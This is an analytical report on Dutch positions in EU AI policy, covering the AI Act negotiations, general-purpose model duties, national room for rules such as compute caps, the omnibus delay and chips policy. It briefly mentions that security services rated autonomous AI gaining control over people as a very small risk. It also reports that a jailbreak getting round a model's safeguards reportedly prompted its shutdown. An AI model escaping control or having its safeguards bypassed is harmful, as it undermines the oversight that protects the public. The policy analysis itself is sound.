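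On 6 December 2022 the member states unanimously adopted the Council's position. Adriaansens and van Huffelen (2022) reported in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022* that the Netherlands supported the text and was satisfied with it, although it had failed to obtain a duty to notify citizens about high-risk AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the meeting, so the Council settled its position on general-purpose AI just before the public and most politicians began to take an interest in it.

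### The answers of October 2023

The European Parliament adopted its own text in June 2023, after six months of excitement and alarm about ChatGPT. It imposed duties directly on the makers of "foundation models", which it defined as models that are trained on broad data at scale, produce general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Before selling such a model, a provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, test the model, document it for other developers and register it. These duties would apply even if nobody used the model for a high-risk purpose.

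Spain held the Council presidency and led the talks with Parliament. The Dutch government had fallen in July, but Rutte's cabinet stayed on as a caretaker until the following summer and continued to take part. In earlier answers to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the cabinet had said that regulating large multi-purpose AI systems, for example through transparency requirements, remained one of its concerns. The digital affairs committee asked for details on 13 October, and the ministers replied a week later. The Tweede Kamer's record of that exchange contains the fullest public statement of the Dutch position.

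The cabinet preferred the Council's definition of general-purpose AI because that definition focused on what people could use a system or model for. It thought Parliament's definition focused too much on the technical model and would therefore become outdated as the technology changed. It also argued that some of Parliament's requirements, such as reducing risks, would work better if they applied to a specific AI system rather than to the model inside it. For example, a hospital that uses a language model to sort patients by urgency knows which mistakes could kill someone, but the company that trained the model may not.

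The cabinet wanted more transparency along the supply chain than the Council's text provided. That text would require the original provider to help only those who turned its system into a high-risk one. The cabinet thought that access to information would help other developers build on general-purpose systems responsibly. It claimed that this would make innovation easier for companies that used the original developers' work, without slowing innovation by the original developers. The claim about the original developers is less convincing, because documentation takes time and can reveal trade secrets. But a developer that sells access to a model usually has to document it for customers anyway, so the extra burden may be small.

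The cabinet went furthest in its third point, that some of the more complex general-purpose systems could pose risks regardless of the context in which people used them. It considered public concern about such systems justified and wanted requirements for them "or possibly the underlying models". It mentioned several options: monitoring developments and mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, or external audits and checks by supervisors. It said the definitions would have to be clear, the requirements future-proof, and the burden on innovation no greater than necessary.

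Under a code of conduct, the companies themselves might write much of the standard they had to meet. An external audit would let an outsider test whether they met it, and a supervisor could also order changes. The cabinet did not choose between these options. It also did not say what made a system complex enough to qualify or give an example of a risk that existed in every context.

The third point is also hard to reconcile with the first. If some risks do not depend on how people use a system, a definition based on use will not help regulators find them. Regulators would need to examine the model itself, as Parliament proposed. The cabinet avoided this contradiction by leaving open whether the requirements should apply to systems or models, but this left the most important part of its position unfinished.

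### A gap in Parliament's text

The cabinet was much more precise about a technical flaw in Parliament's text. Under the Council's text, an employer that started using an ordinary chatbot to decide which job applicants to interview would become the provider of a new high-risk system, because it had changed the chatbot's purpose. The employer would have to meet the high-risk requirements, and the chatbot's maker would have to supply the necessary information unless the maker had excluded such uses.

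Under Parliament's text, the employer would become a provider only if it substantially modified the chatbot. If it just typed in the applicants' CVs and asked for a ranking, the high-risk rules would not apply to it. The cabinet considered this a gap that the final act had to close, even though Parliament's text regulated the foundation models behind some of these systems.

Parliament's text was also stricter about general-purpose systems that someone had modified for a high-risk use. The original provider had to give extensive help and could not avoid this duty by excluding such uses in its terms. The cabinet noted the difference but did not say which rule it preferred.

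### Biometrics and other high-risk uses

The Dutch demands on how governments and companies could use AI on people, particularly for biometric identification, were more detailed than those on general-purpose AI models. The cabinet supported a ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with narrower exceptions than the Council's. It wanted to require an imminent threat to life and remove threats to "health" as a ground. It also wanted to delete an exception for crimes that carried at least five years in prison under national law, because a member state could use it against people whose sexual orientation it had made a crime. The cabinet opposed Parliament's ban on systems that predict offending and wanted to classify them as high-risk instead. It supported Parliament's plan to add recommendation algorithms to the high-risk list, and it kept asking for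 a duty to notify citizens.

### Between Parliament and the three largest member states

Germany circulated a non-paper on general-purpose AI and foundation models in early September 2023. The PVV, the radical-right party that won the Dutch election that November, thought it was much too early to restrict these technologies and asked the cabinet to join the German position. The cabinet replied that it knew the paper but would not discuss other member states' positions because they were confidential. The cabinet's own call for requirements on complex systems was clearly not what the PVV wanted, but the reply does not show whether it also conflicted with the German paper.

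The public evidence is better for November. The talks had been moving towards a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable, when France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. Reuters reported on 18 November that the three governments had agreed on a joint paper. They argued that the risks lay in how AI was applied, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish model cards describing a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could add them later if companies broke the code.

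The Dutch cabinet had used almost the same phrase about self-regulation a month earlier. It also shared the three governments' view that use was central to risk. But it had said that some systems were risky in any context, which the joint paper effectively denied, and it was willing to consider outside audits and checks by supervisors. On those points it was closer to Parliament, as this comparison shows:

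| Issue | Dutch cabinet, October 2023 | European Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risk lies | Mostly in use, but some complex systems are risky in any context | In foundation models as well as their use | In applications |
| What to define | What a system or model can be used for | The technical model | Foundation models, but only for the purposes of a code |
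| Information for others | More transparency along the supply chain | Documentation and instructions for other developers | Model cards |
| How to control developers | Codes, audits or supervisors' checks | Binding duties in the act | Mandatory codes, without sanctions at first |

A middle position may have been easier for the Netherlands than for France or Germany. Both of those countries had a young company building large language models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. The Netherlands had no comparable company. Dutch businesses were more likely to buy a general-purpose model than to sell one, so transparency from the original developer would mostly benefit them.

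The Dutch position could also have mattered more than the country's size suggests. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the EU's population, enough to block a law in the Council if a fourth member state, such as the Netherlands, joined them. There is no public evidence that the three governments asked it to join, or of what it said in the Council's closed meetings that month. It is unknown whether the cabinet preferred codes or audits by then. The cabinet said in October that several governments had shared their provisional views informally, some of them in writing, so an unpublished Dutch paper may have existed.

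### The two-tier compromise

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It created two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models.

Article 53 of the act requires all providers of such models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

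The second tier covers models with systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Their providers must also evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

The act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Ten thousand Nvidia A100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, would take about three months to perform that many. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the tier because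 of its capabilities or reach, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops.

The Dutch cabinet got much of what it had asked for in October. The duty to inform companies further down the supply chain applies to all general-purpose models except most open-source ones, which is broader than the Council's original rule. Article 25 also closes the gap that the cabinet had found in Parliament's text. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to select job applicants, and so changes its intended purpose to a high-risk one, becomes a provider of a high-risk system even if it has not altered the software. The chatbot's maker must then cooperate unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, an exception that preserves part of the Council's exclusion.

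The final definition only partly matched the Dutch preference. It defines a general-purpose model mainly by the range of tasks it can perform and whether it can be built into other systems, which resembles what the Dutch wanted. But the duties apply to the model, as Parliament wanted, and the second tier begins at a technical threshold. In October the cabinet had mentioned computing power only when describing Parliament's definition, which it criticised for relying on the technical features of models. A fixed number of operations is open to the same criticism, since developers may later achieve the same capabilities with less training. The Commission can adjust the number, but this helps only if it notices such advances in time.

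The second tier does write into law the Dutch idea that some systems are risky in any context. Providers have to deal with systemic risks even if nobody has yet used the model for anything on the high-risk list. The act also adopted part of the Franco-German-Italian approach by letting companies show that they comply by following a code of practice. Unlike the code in the joint paper, this one supports binding duties, and the Commission can fine providers that breach them.

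It is unclear how much of this was due to the Dutch. Spain and the Commission drafted the compromises, and several other governments probably wanted the same changes. For example, negotiators closed the gap in Parliament's text mostly by keeping a rule from the Council's position, which all 27 member states had supported.

### The Dutch vote

The Dutch ambassador and those of the other 26 member states approved the compromise on 2 February 2024. France held out almost until the end. Parliament approved the text in March, the Council formally adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

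On 1 March, the foreign minister, Bruins Slot (2024), gave the cabinet's general view of the act in a *Fiche* about a Commission plan to support AI companies. The cabinet wrote that the EU had taken major steps, and that the act provided clear rules for safe and trustworthy AI and promoted innovation. The cabinet did not say whether the two tiers were too strict or not strict enough.

In October, the cabinet had asked what rules the most complex AI systems needed. Less than five months later, companies outside the EU were developing most general-purpose models, helped by billions in investment, and the cabinet's main worry was now that Europe would come to depend on models that did not reflect its norms and values. It also wanted Europe to build more of its own, with more investment in data, computing power, algorithms and talent, and it supported the development of AI chips within the EU.

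## What the AI Act leaves to The Hague, and Dutch positions in later EU debates

When the Netherlands voted for the AI Act, it got some of the rules it wanted but gave up most of its freedom to write others. Dutch authorities still supervise most AI systems, but the Dutch parliament can add very little to the rules they apply. Since 2024, Dutch ministers have therefore mostly tried to influence how the EU revises and applies its law.

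### A law for the internal market

The AI Act is based mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU align national laws to make the internal market work. A company that meets the common rules can then sell in all 27 member states. A government that adds its own requirements, even sensible ones, recreates a trade barrier.

According to the AI Act's first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), a member state may limit how companies develop, sell or use AI systems only where the act expressly allows it. If the Tweede Kamer required a Dutch laboratory to test every customer-service chatbot before its release, the requirement would probably be unlawful, because the EU has already decided how much to demand of chatbots. The act requires little more of such a chatbot than making clear to people that they are dealing with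 a machine.

*Legal imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, calls the act a "constitutional oddity" because it occupies almost the entire field of AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of them. The act occupies the field through maximum harmonisation, which rules out both stricter and looser national rules. The article concludes that the act's main effect is probably to displace national rules, although most public debate is about the duties.

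Member states may still adopt stricter laws on the use of facial recognition in public places, and laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. Article 114 also lets a state introduce a stricter rule after the EU has harmonised a field, but only with the Commission's approval. The state must have new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state, so fear of dangerous AI models meets neither condition.

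The act has probably also moved treaty-making on AI towards Brussels, since only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect common EU rules. In April 2026, GroenLinks-PvdA members of the Tweede Kamer noted that the EU had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on behalf of all its member states. The signature did not cover Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba, three Caribbean islands that belong to the Netherlands but lie outside the EU's territory. The members asked why, and whether the Dutch government could still bring the islands under the convention on its own.

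### The national security exclusion

Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The act does not apply when Dutch military intelligence uses a system to find missile launchers in satellite images, but it does apply if the police use the same system to find cannabis farms. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion partly on the EU Treaty's clause on national security.

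The exclusion for military and security systems depends on a system's use, so it does little for a law that restricts commercial developers to protect the country. The general reference to national powers looks more promising, but the EU's Court of Justice has made such clauses hard to use. In Privacy International (2020), the United Kingdom had ordered telecoms companies to pass data about their customers' communications to its intelligence agencies. The Court held that EU law applied, even though the purpose was national security, because the order regulated what private companies did. A Dutch limit on AI developers would also regulate what private companies do.

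*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis published on Verfassungsblog, argues that Article 2(3) contradicts the Court's earlier case law, so a future ruling might narrow it. It also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, to which the AI Act does apply. Dutch ministers defend their export controls on public security grounds, so they would have to explain why a limit on AI models was a matter of national security instead.

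### Who supervises the most capable models

The AI Act's heaviest duties, in Article 55, apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the main test for this group is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Passing the threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the group.

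Crossing the threshold triggers these duties, but none of them caps compute. A company may train a model with ten or a hundred times as many operations as the threshold, provided that it manages the risks.

Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust this work to its AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office as the sole authority for these models. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could use its enforcement powers only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

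The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, have it withdrawn from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how it will get access to models, choose independent experts and conduct proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission's powers do not clearly include stopping a training run before there is a model to withdraw.

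Dutch regulators can ask the Commission to act but cannot themselves investigate the model's provider under these rules. A Dutch company that builds a product on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office under the EU AI Act's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024).

### Could a Dutch law cap training runs?

If the Dutch parliament banned training a model in the Netherlands with more than 10^26 operations, supporters could argue that the law regulates something the EU chose to leave alone. The AI Act has no such ceiling, and a protocol to the treaties limits the loss of national power to the elements that an EU act governs. Supporters could also cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, the phase in which training happens. Recital 1 mentions development, but it refers to AI systems, not models, and the Court has held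 that a recital cannot override an act's articles.

A developer challenging the law would reply that the EU already regulates large training runs. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A provider must notify the Commission once it learns that its training will exceed the threshold, which may be well before the training ends. The EU's legislators considered training compute and chose to attach duties to it without prohibiting anything. A Dutch ban would replace that choice. Dutch inspectors would also have to check the same training runs as the AI Office, although Article 88 centralises supervision of the EU duties. And since the act explicitly permits stricter national rules on facial recognition and workers' rights, the lack of a similar clause on compute looks less like permission.

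The developer has the better argument, at least for a model it intends to sell in the EU. The Dutch government's position would be stronger for a model that nobody planned to offer there, because most of the act's duties depend on a model being offered in the EU. No court has decided either case.

Even if the AI Act left room for the cap, the Netherlands would have to justify it under EU treaty rules on free movement of services and freedom of establishment. Public security could be a legitimate reason, but the government would have to show the cap was suitable and necessary. That would be difficult, because a company could train the same model in Belgium and offer it in Rotterdam, and the Dutch authorities could not keep it out. An EU-wide cap would not have this weakness, but only the EU could adopt one.

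Rules with a purpose other than regulating AI are legally safer. Since 2022 the Dutch government has barred new data centres of more than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts from almost the entire country because of the land and electricity they need. The ban does not regulate AI, but it limits how much computing power a company can assemble in one place, whatever that limit might be worth as a promise to other states. But if ministers openly used planning law to slow AI development, a court might treat the measure as an AI rule.

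The government also has some freedom as a user of AI. Gill-Pedro, a law scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law does not cover a public authority's decision to avoid using AI, or to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights more thoroughly than the act requires. The argument draws on the Court's case law on "selling arrangements", such as shop opening hours, which member states may regulate as long as they treat domestic and foreign goods equally. If Gill-Pedro is right, Dutch ministries could refuse to use models above a certain size, and providers could not challenge them under internal market law. This would limit the government's own use of AI but have little effect on what developers train.

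### The Dutch implementing bill

Supervision of most other AI systems remains national. On 20 April 2026, the government published a bill that assigns this work to Dutch regulators. An account by the law firm Bird & Bird, published by Conventus Law, describes how the bill divides the work:

- The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, would supervise prohibited practices, transparency duties and most high-risk uses, including recruitment, education and law enforcement.
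- The financial markets authority and the central bank would supervise banks and other financial institutions.
- The digital infrastructure authority and the transport inspectorate would supervise AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and drinking water.
- Existing product regulators would cover AI built into the products they already inspect.

The courts get a separate arrangement to protect their independence. The procurator general at the Supreme Court and the chair of the Council of State's judicial division would oversee AI in their respective parts of the judiciary. All eight market regulators would jointly run a regulatory sandbox.

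The government said it aimed for "pure and low-burden" implementation of the AI Act. According to Bird & Bird, it did not add Dutch requirements even where the Act's limited exceptions allowed them. This probably reflects a political preference more than a legal constraint, since the cabinet had promised to reduce the regulatory burden on business.

The bill was also late. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Dutch consultation began more than eight months later and ran until 1 June 2026. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged a newly formed government to speed up implementation, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*. Without an implementing law, no Dutch authority can fine a company under the act, even for practices that the EU has banned since February 2025.

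### Clarify or delay

In the debate over revising the AI Act, the Netherlands first argued that companies needed clearer rules more than extra time. *Dutch want to clarify AI rules instead of delaying them* (Henning, 2025), an October 2025 article in the EU news outlet Euractiv, reported on a Dutch position paper that made this argument. The next month, the cabinet shared a non-paper on digital regulation with parliament, possibly the same document. The non-paper asked the EU to keep the goals of its digital laws intact, develop practical tools for compliance and strengthen European supervision.

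On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. Its most important change would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. For uses such as recruitment, the rules would start six months after the Commission decided that enough standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they would start twelve months after that decision, and no later than August 2028.

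Foreign minister van Weel (2025) sent parliament the cabinet's assessment on 12 December. The cabinet accepted the legal basis in Article 114 and supported many of the simplifications. But it wanted fixed start dates, because making the start depend on a Commission decision would leave companies uncertain. If there had to be a delay, it preferred a shorter one, such as nine months for uses like recruitment. Within about two months, the cabinet had moved from opposing a delay to negotiating over its length.

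The cabinet also wanted stronger European supervision, but insisted that the money for it come from within the agreed EU budget. The AI Office expected to need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 38 of them additional.

Willemijn Aerdts, the junior minister for the digital economy, reported on the negotiations in the Dutch government's *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (2026) on 6 March. She was positive about the compromise that the member states were expected to reach, but said that a shorter delay lacked enough support in the Council. The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), met several other Dutch requests:

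| Subject | What the cabinet wanted | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |
| Delay for uses such as recruitment | Nine months, for example | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Keep the duty | Kept, with less information required |
| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Risks in proportion to the purpose | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
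| AI training for staff | A clearer duty | A duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |

The date in the second row is from datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). The nine-month delay the Dutch wanted would have ended in May 2027, seven months before that date.

The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models or the date on which the Commission gained its enforcement powers over them. To justify the delay, the law's second recital attributes the extra burden on companies partly to late technical standards and partly to member states that were slow to set up their supervision. This was awkward for The Hague, because the Netherlands was one of those states. It had asked for clarity instead of delay, but Dutch companies did not yet know for certain which regulator would supervise them.

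### Power over AI systems

Aerdts also described a dispute about the AI Office's powers. The Commission wanted the office to be the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Governments worried about organisations that developed both the model and the system. If a police force developed its own model and used it to analyse evidence, an EU office might end up supervising police work, which touches on national powers. Aerdts expected more organisations to do both as developing such models became more common.

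The final law makes the AI Office the sole supervisor when the same company or group made both the model and the system. National authorities keep some cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervisor, and they also supervise organisations outside the provider's group. A Dutch hospital that uses a chatbot therefore answers to a Dutch regulator, while the AI Office supervises the company that made both the chatbot and its model.

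### Parliament and the final vote

The Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer, had placed a scrutiny reservation on the omnibus, so the cabinet could not fully commit itself in Brussels until it had discussed the proposal with the senators. They were due to meet on 17 March, but Aerdts expected the member states' ambassadors to settle the Council's position on 13 March. She asked the senators to lift the reservation and warned that keeping it could weaken the Dutch position in the remaining negotiations.

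In the Tweede Kamer, GroenLinks-PvdA wanted the AI Act implemented quickly and fully, with as few changes as possible. It had also repeatedly asked for a ban on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The omnibus eventually included such a ban.

The ambassadors approved the deal with the European Parliament on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026), and the Council adopted the law on 29 June (Council, *Voting result*, 2026). A Dutch vote against it would have been surprising, given how positive Aerdts had been in March.

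### The code of practice

The omnibus also left in place the main instrument for the most capable models, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the act. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, researchers and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

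The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must decide in advance which risks it will accept, and may continue to develop or release a model only if it judges the risks to be within those limits. The chapter sets no maximum amount of compute, but it weakens the case for a Dutch cap because the EU's system already covers when companies should not proceed.

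The Dutch government does not seem to have published a detailed position on the code. In 2023 it had considered both codes of conduct and external audits, and the code combines elements of the two, since it calls for outside evaluators in many cases. The Netherlands has a seat on the AI Board, where member states advise on the code, but the AI Office monitors whether companies keep to it.

### Technological sovereignty

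The aim of Dutch papers on industrial policy is different: to give Europe more AI and chips of its own. In November 2025 the cabinet assessed Apply AI, a Commission strategy to increase the use of AI in Europe. Van Weel wrote that Europe could not lead in every kind of advanced AI and should choose niches where it was already strong or that were essential to its autonomy. The cabinet doubted that a planned "Frontier AI" initiative would achieve its aims, because its scope was broad and advanced models were expensive to develop.

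The assessment also shows why member states have more freedom here. In research, the EU can act without preventing member states from acting too. In industrial policy, it can only support, coordinate or supplement what they do. The Hague can therefore choose which AI projects to fund, within the EU's rules on state aid.

In April 2026, before the Commission presented new laws on cloud computing, AI and chips, the Netherlands circulated a non-paper, *An integrated approach for the EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). Its central idea was a "Sovereign Tech Stack", in which European cloud and AI services would create demand for European chips, and better chips would improve those services. The Dutch government accepted that the EU would often still need foreign technology, and wanted any preference for European suppliers in public procurement to be temporary and limited to critical areas.

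The paper proposed that the EU speed up strategically important data centres but leave planning and permits to national and local authorities, which would preserve the Dutch power to refuse large sites. It also proposed that Europe preserve and create "control points" in supply chains, meaning products that others cannot easily do without. ASML's EUV machines are the obvious example, though the paper did not mention the company.

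### Gigafactories

The government was more cautious about spending money. The EU wants to help build AI gigafactories, which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips for training the largest models. According to Techzine's *Dutch take a wait-and-see approach to AI gigafactories*, Aerdts wrote to parliament that the budget had no room for a Dutch contribution, so the Netherlands would not reserve capacity in them. The government is instead investing €71 million in a smaller AI facility in Groningen.

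Aerdts gave practical reasons. The Dutch electricity grid is congested, land is scarce, and it is uncertain how many Dutch organisations need that much computing power. The government prefers to buy capacity elsewhere when it needs it. This is sensible if other countries build enough and are willing to sell, but it fits less well with the non-paper's concern about dependence. It would also leave the Netherlands with little influence over how other countries use the largest European sites.

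None of this is a policy to limit AI. Aerdts wanted private investors to take the lead and saw the government's main role as improving conditions for them. If a company offered to pay for a gigafactory and found enough land and power, her reasoning would not require the government to refuse.

### The revision of the Chips Act

The first EU Chips Act, from 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's forecast was 11.7%. In March 2025 the Netherlands launched a coalition of nine member states to push for a new approach, and by September all 27 had signed its declaration calling for a revised act.

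The non-paper of April 2026 argued that the revision should put less emphasis on large factories and more on demand. It proposed criteria for "trustworthy" chips, based on security, a transparent supply chain and their value to European industry. Public authorities and European cloud companies would then provide a market for them. The non-paper also supported partnerships with foreign producers of the most advanced chips, as well as open designs such as RISC-V, a chip architecture that companies can use without paying for a licence.

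The Dutch paper plays down chip factories in Europe, although ASML would benefit from more factories anywhere. But ASML already has more orders for EUV machines than it can easily fill, while European chip designers struggle to find customers. The Dutch proposals would address the designers' shortage of customers.

A cap on AI chip production would conflict with this policy. The non-paper treats growing demand from AI as the way to build a stronger European chip industry, and does not propose limiting that industry's output. A Dutch minister who supported a worldwide cap would have to explain to the other member states why Europe should stop expanding just as it was trying to catch up.

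## What the Dutch government says about AI risk and compute governance

In its April 2026 non-paper on technological sovereignty, the Dutch government treated computing power as something Europe needed more of. In July it added, in one sentence of its International AI Strategy, that powerful AI infrastructure might also need international oversight. In that sentence the government says it is exploring compute governance, which means steering AI development through rules on chips, data centres and the computation used in training. This promises very little, but it seems to be the nearest thing to a public Dutch position on limiting AI chips.

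### Misuse first

Dutch thinking about AI risk has centred on people misusing the technology. In December 2024 the civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV) published a joint analysis of AI and national security. They concluded that AI would probably strengthen almost all existing threats to the Netherlands, according to the cabinet's summary in Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025).

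The services also considered AI that acts autonomously and gains control over people. Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, quotes their judgement that this was no threat to national security "for now" and that the chance of it affecting national security was "very small". They expected the danger over the next few years to come mainly from people deliberately using AI to do harm.

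This judgement affects which remedies look sensible. A government that worries about misuse will improve its cybersecurity and refuse exports to particular buyers. A cap on the number of AI chips makes more sense if AI systems might become uncontrollable whoever owns them, a possibility the services had largely set aside.

In June 2025 the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises the government on foreign policy, published a report on AI, power and democratic values. The council advised the government to keep the EU's digital rules, partly to stop large technology companies from gaining more power. It also recommended that the Netherlands lead a group of European countries in building their own strategic AI capacity, and work more closely with France and Germany in particular. It advised ministers to align domestic and foreign policy on AI and to take the lead in bodies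 such as the Council of Europe and the UN, with a focus on safety, accountability and eliminating the most harmful forms of AI.

The cabinet fully endorsed the council's analysis on 12 December 2025 and said it was working on an international strategy, which it had promised after a parliamentary motion of May 2024. It described a race between the United States and China, with huge investments aimed at being first to reach a breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). It concluded that the Netherlands and Europe should strengthen their own position, but did not suggest that anyone should slow the race down.

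The cabinet also named the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Japan as possible partners outside the EU for building more AI capacity. South Korea and Japan would be useful partners for an agreement on limits too, because South Korea makes much of the world's memory and Japan makes chip equipment.

### No point at which development must stop

In June 2026 a committee of the Tweede Kamer asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, Aerdts (2026) replied on 16 June that AI was getting better step by step at more and more tasks, and that nobody could foresee exactly how this would change society. The cabinet therefore wanted to use the opportunities, reduce the risks and adjust its policy as the effects became clear, rather than prepare for one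 specific scenario.

She wrote that the law set no limit beyond which AI development was prohibited. She pointed to the AI Act's extra duties for the most capable models and noted that the EU could later change the act's risk categories. Her account of the law was accurate, but she did not answer the committee's question about where the government itself would set a limit.

The committee also asked whether dependence on American AI companies made the government less willing or able to regulate them. Aerdts said it did not and cited the AI Act as evidence. The act shows that the EU could agree on rules in 2024, but enforcing them against a company whose models European businesses rely on is a harder test. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers when she wrote.

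### The loss of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, four days before that letter, Dutch users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes them, had switched them off after an American export control decision. It had previously shared its Mythos model with selected organisations in vital sectors so that they could find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. Aerdts told parliament that Anthropic had suspended access for everyone, including Americans, and that the Dutch cabinet had received no warning. At the end of June the American government let about 100 cybersecurity and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, and by the end of August it had ended the restrictions.

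Two members of D66, the prime minister's own party, asked whether the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models showed that others could switch Europe's access to AI on and off to exert pressure. Aerdts agreed on 31 August that the Netherlands depended on American providers for the most advanced AI and that Europe had nothing comparable to the two models (Aerdts, 2026, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*). She wanted to build up European capacity and, until that existed, to work with EU partners and other "middle powers" to secure access.

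At the same time, she rated the direct effect on Dutch competitiveness as low because enough good alternatives remained. She left continuity plans to the organisations that use the models, because a Dutch cybersecurity law requires them to manage such risks themselves. When the members also asked how the government was preparing for a sudden loss of access, she replied that the cabinet did not discuss such analyses in public but could inform the Tweede Kamer in confidence.

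Ministers were also worried about what the models could do. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*, Van Weel and Aerdts (2026) warned on 1 June that attackers could use models like Mythos to find software weaknesses much faster and on a larger scale. Their warning followed reports that unauthorised people might have got hold of Mythos. Van Weel had by then moved from foreign affairs to justice. Aerdts (2026) was blunter on 30 June in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, writing that such models were a threat to Dutch cybersecurity and that someone would plausibly use one against Dutch interests in time.

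Aerdts and van Weel offered mostly defensive remedies. They told organisations to keep their basic security in order and encouraged AI companies to join the EU's code of practice. They thought it was too early to impose more transparency duties on developers, because the AI Act's duties had only recently begun to apply. They were also reluctant to let the government use Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own systems, partly because that would make the government dependent on the supplier. In August, though, Aerdts acknowledged that companies without access to the most advanced models might eventually become less able to find and repair their own weaknesses.

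The cabinet worried both about Mythos being available and about losing access to it, and these concerns conflict when a government has to decide on limits. The D66 members wrote that a jailbreak of Mythos, a way around its safeguards, had led to the shutdown. If they were right, Washington was acting on much the same danger that Dutch ministers had described eleven days earlier. The Dutch government still saw the decision mainly as a problem of access, as Chinese chipmakers might see Dutch decisions on ASML's machines.

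Aerdts argued for staying calm because openly available models were coming close to the best closed ones and much of a model's ability came from its "harness", the software around it. In the June letter, she and van Weel cited leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code may show how the tool directs a model, but not how well a weaker model would perform with the same tool. If the argument is right anyway, it also weakens the case for compute governance, because rules for the largest training runs would do little about capable open models that anyone can download and run with good software.

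### The International AI Strategy

Three ministers, Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, sent the strategy to parliament on 3 July, while the American restrictions were still a live issue. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* has three goals, each with four lines of action:

1. Competitiveness: helping Dutch AI companies export, attracting investment and talent, and expanding European AI infrastructure and chip production.
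2. Sovereignty: reducing risky dependence on others, and using Dutch and European strengths in the AI supply chain strategically.
3. Responsible and safe use: promoting rules and standards that protect human rights, democracy and international stability.

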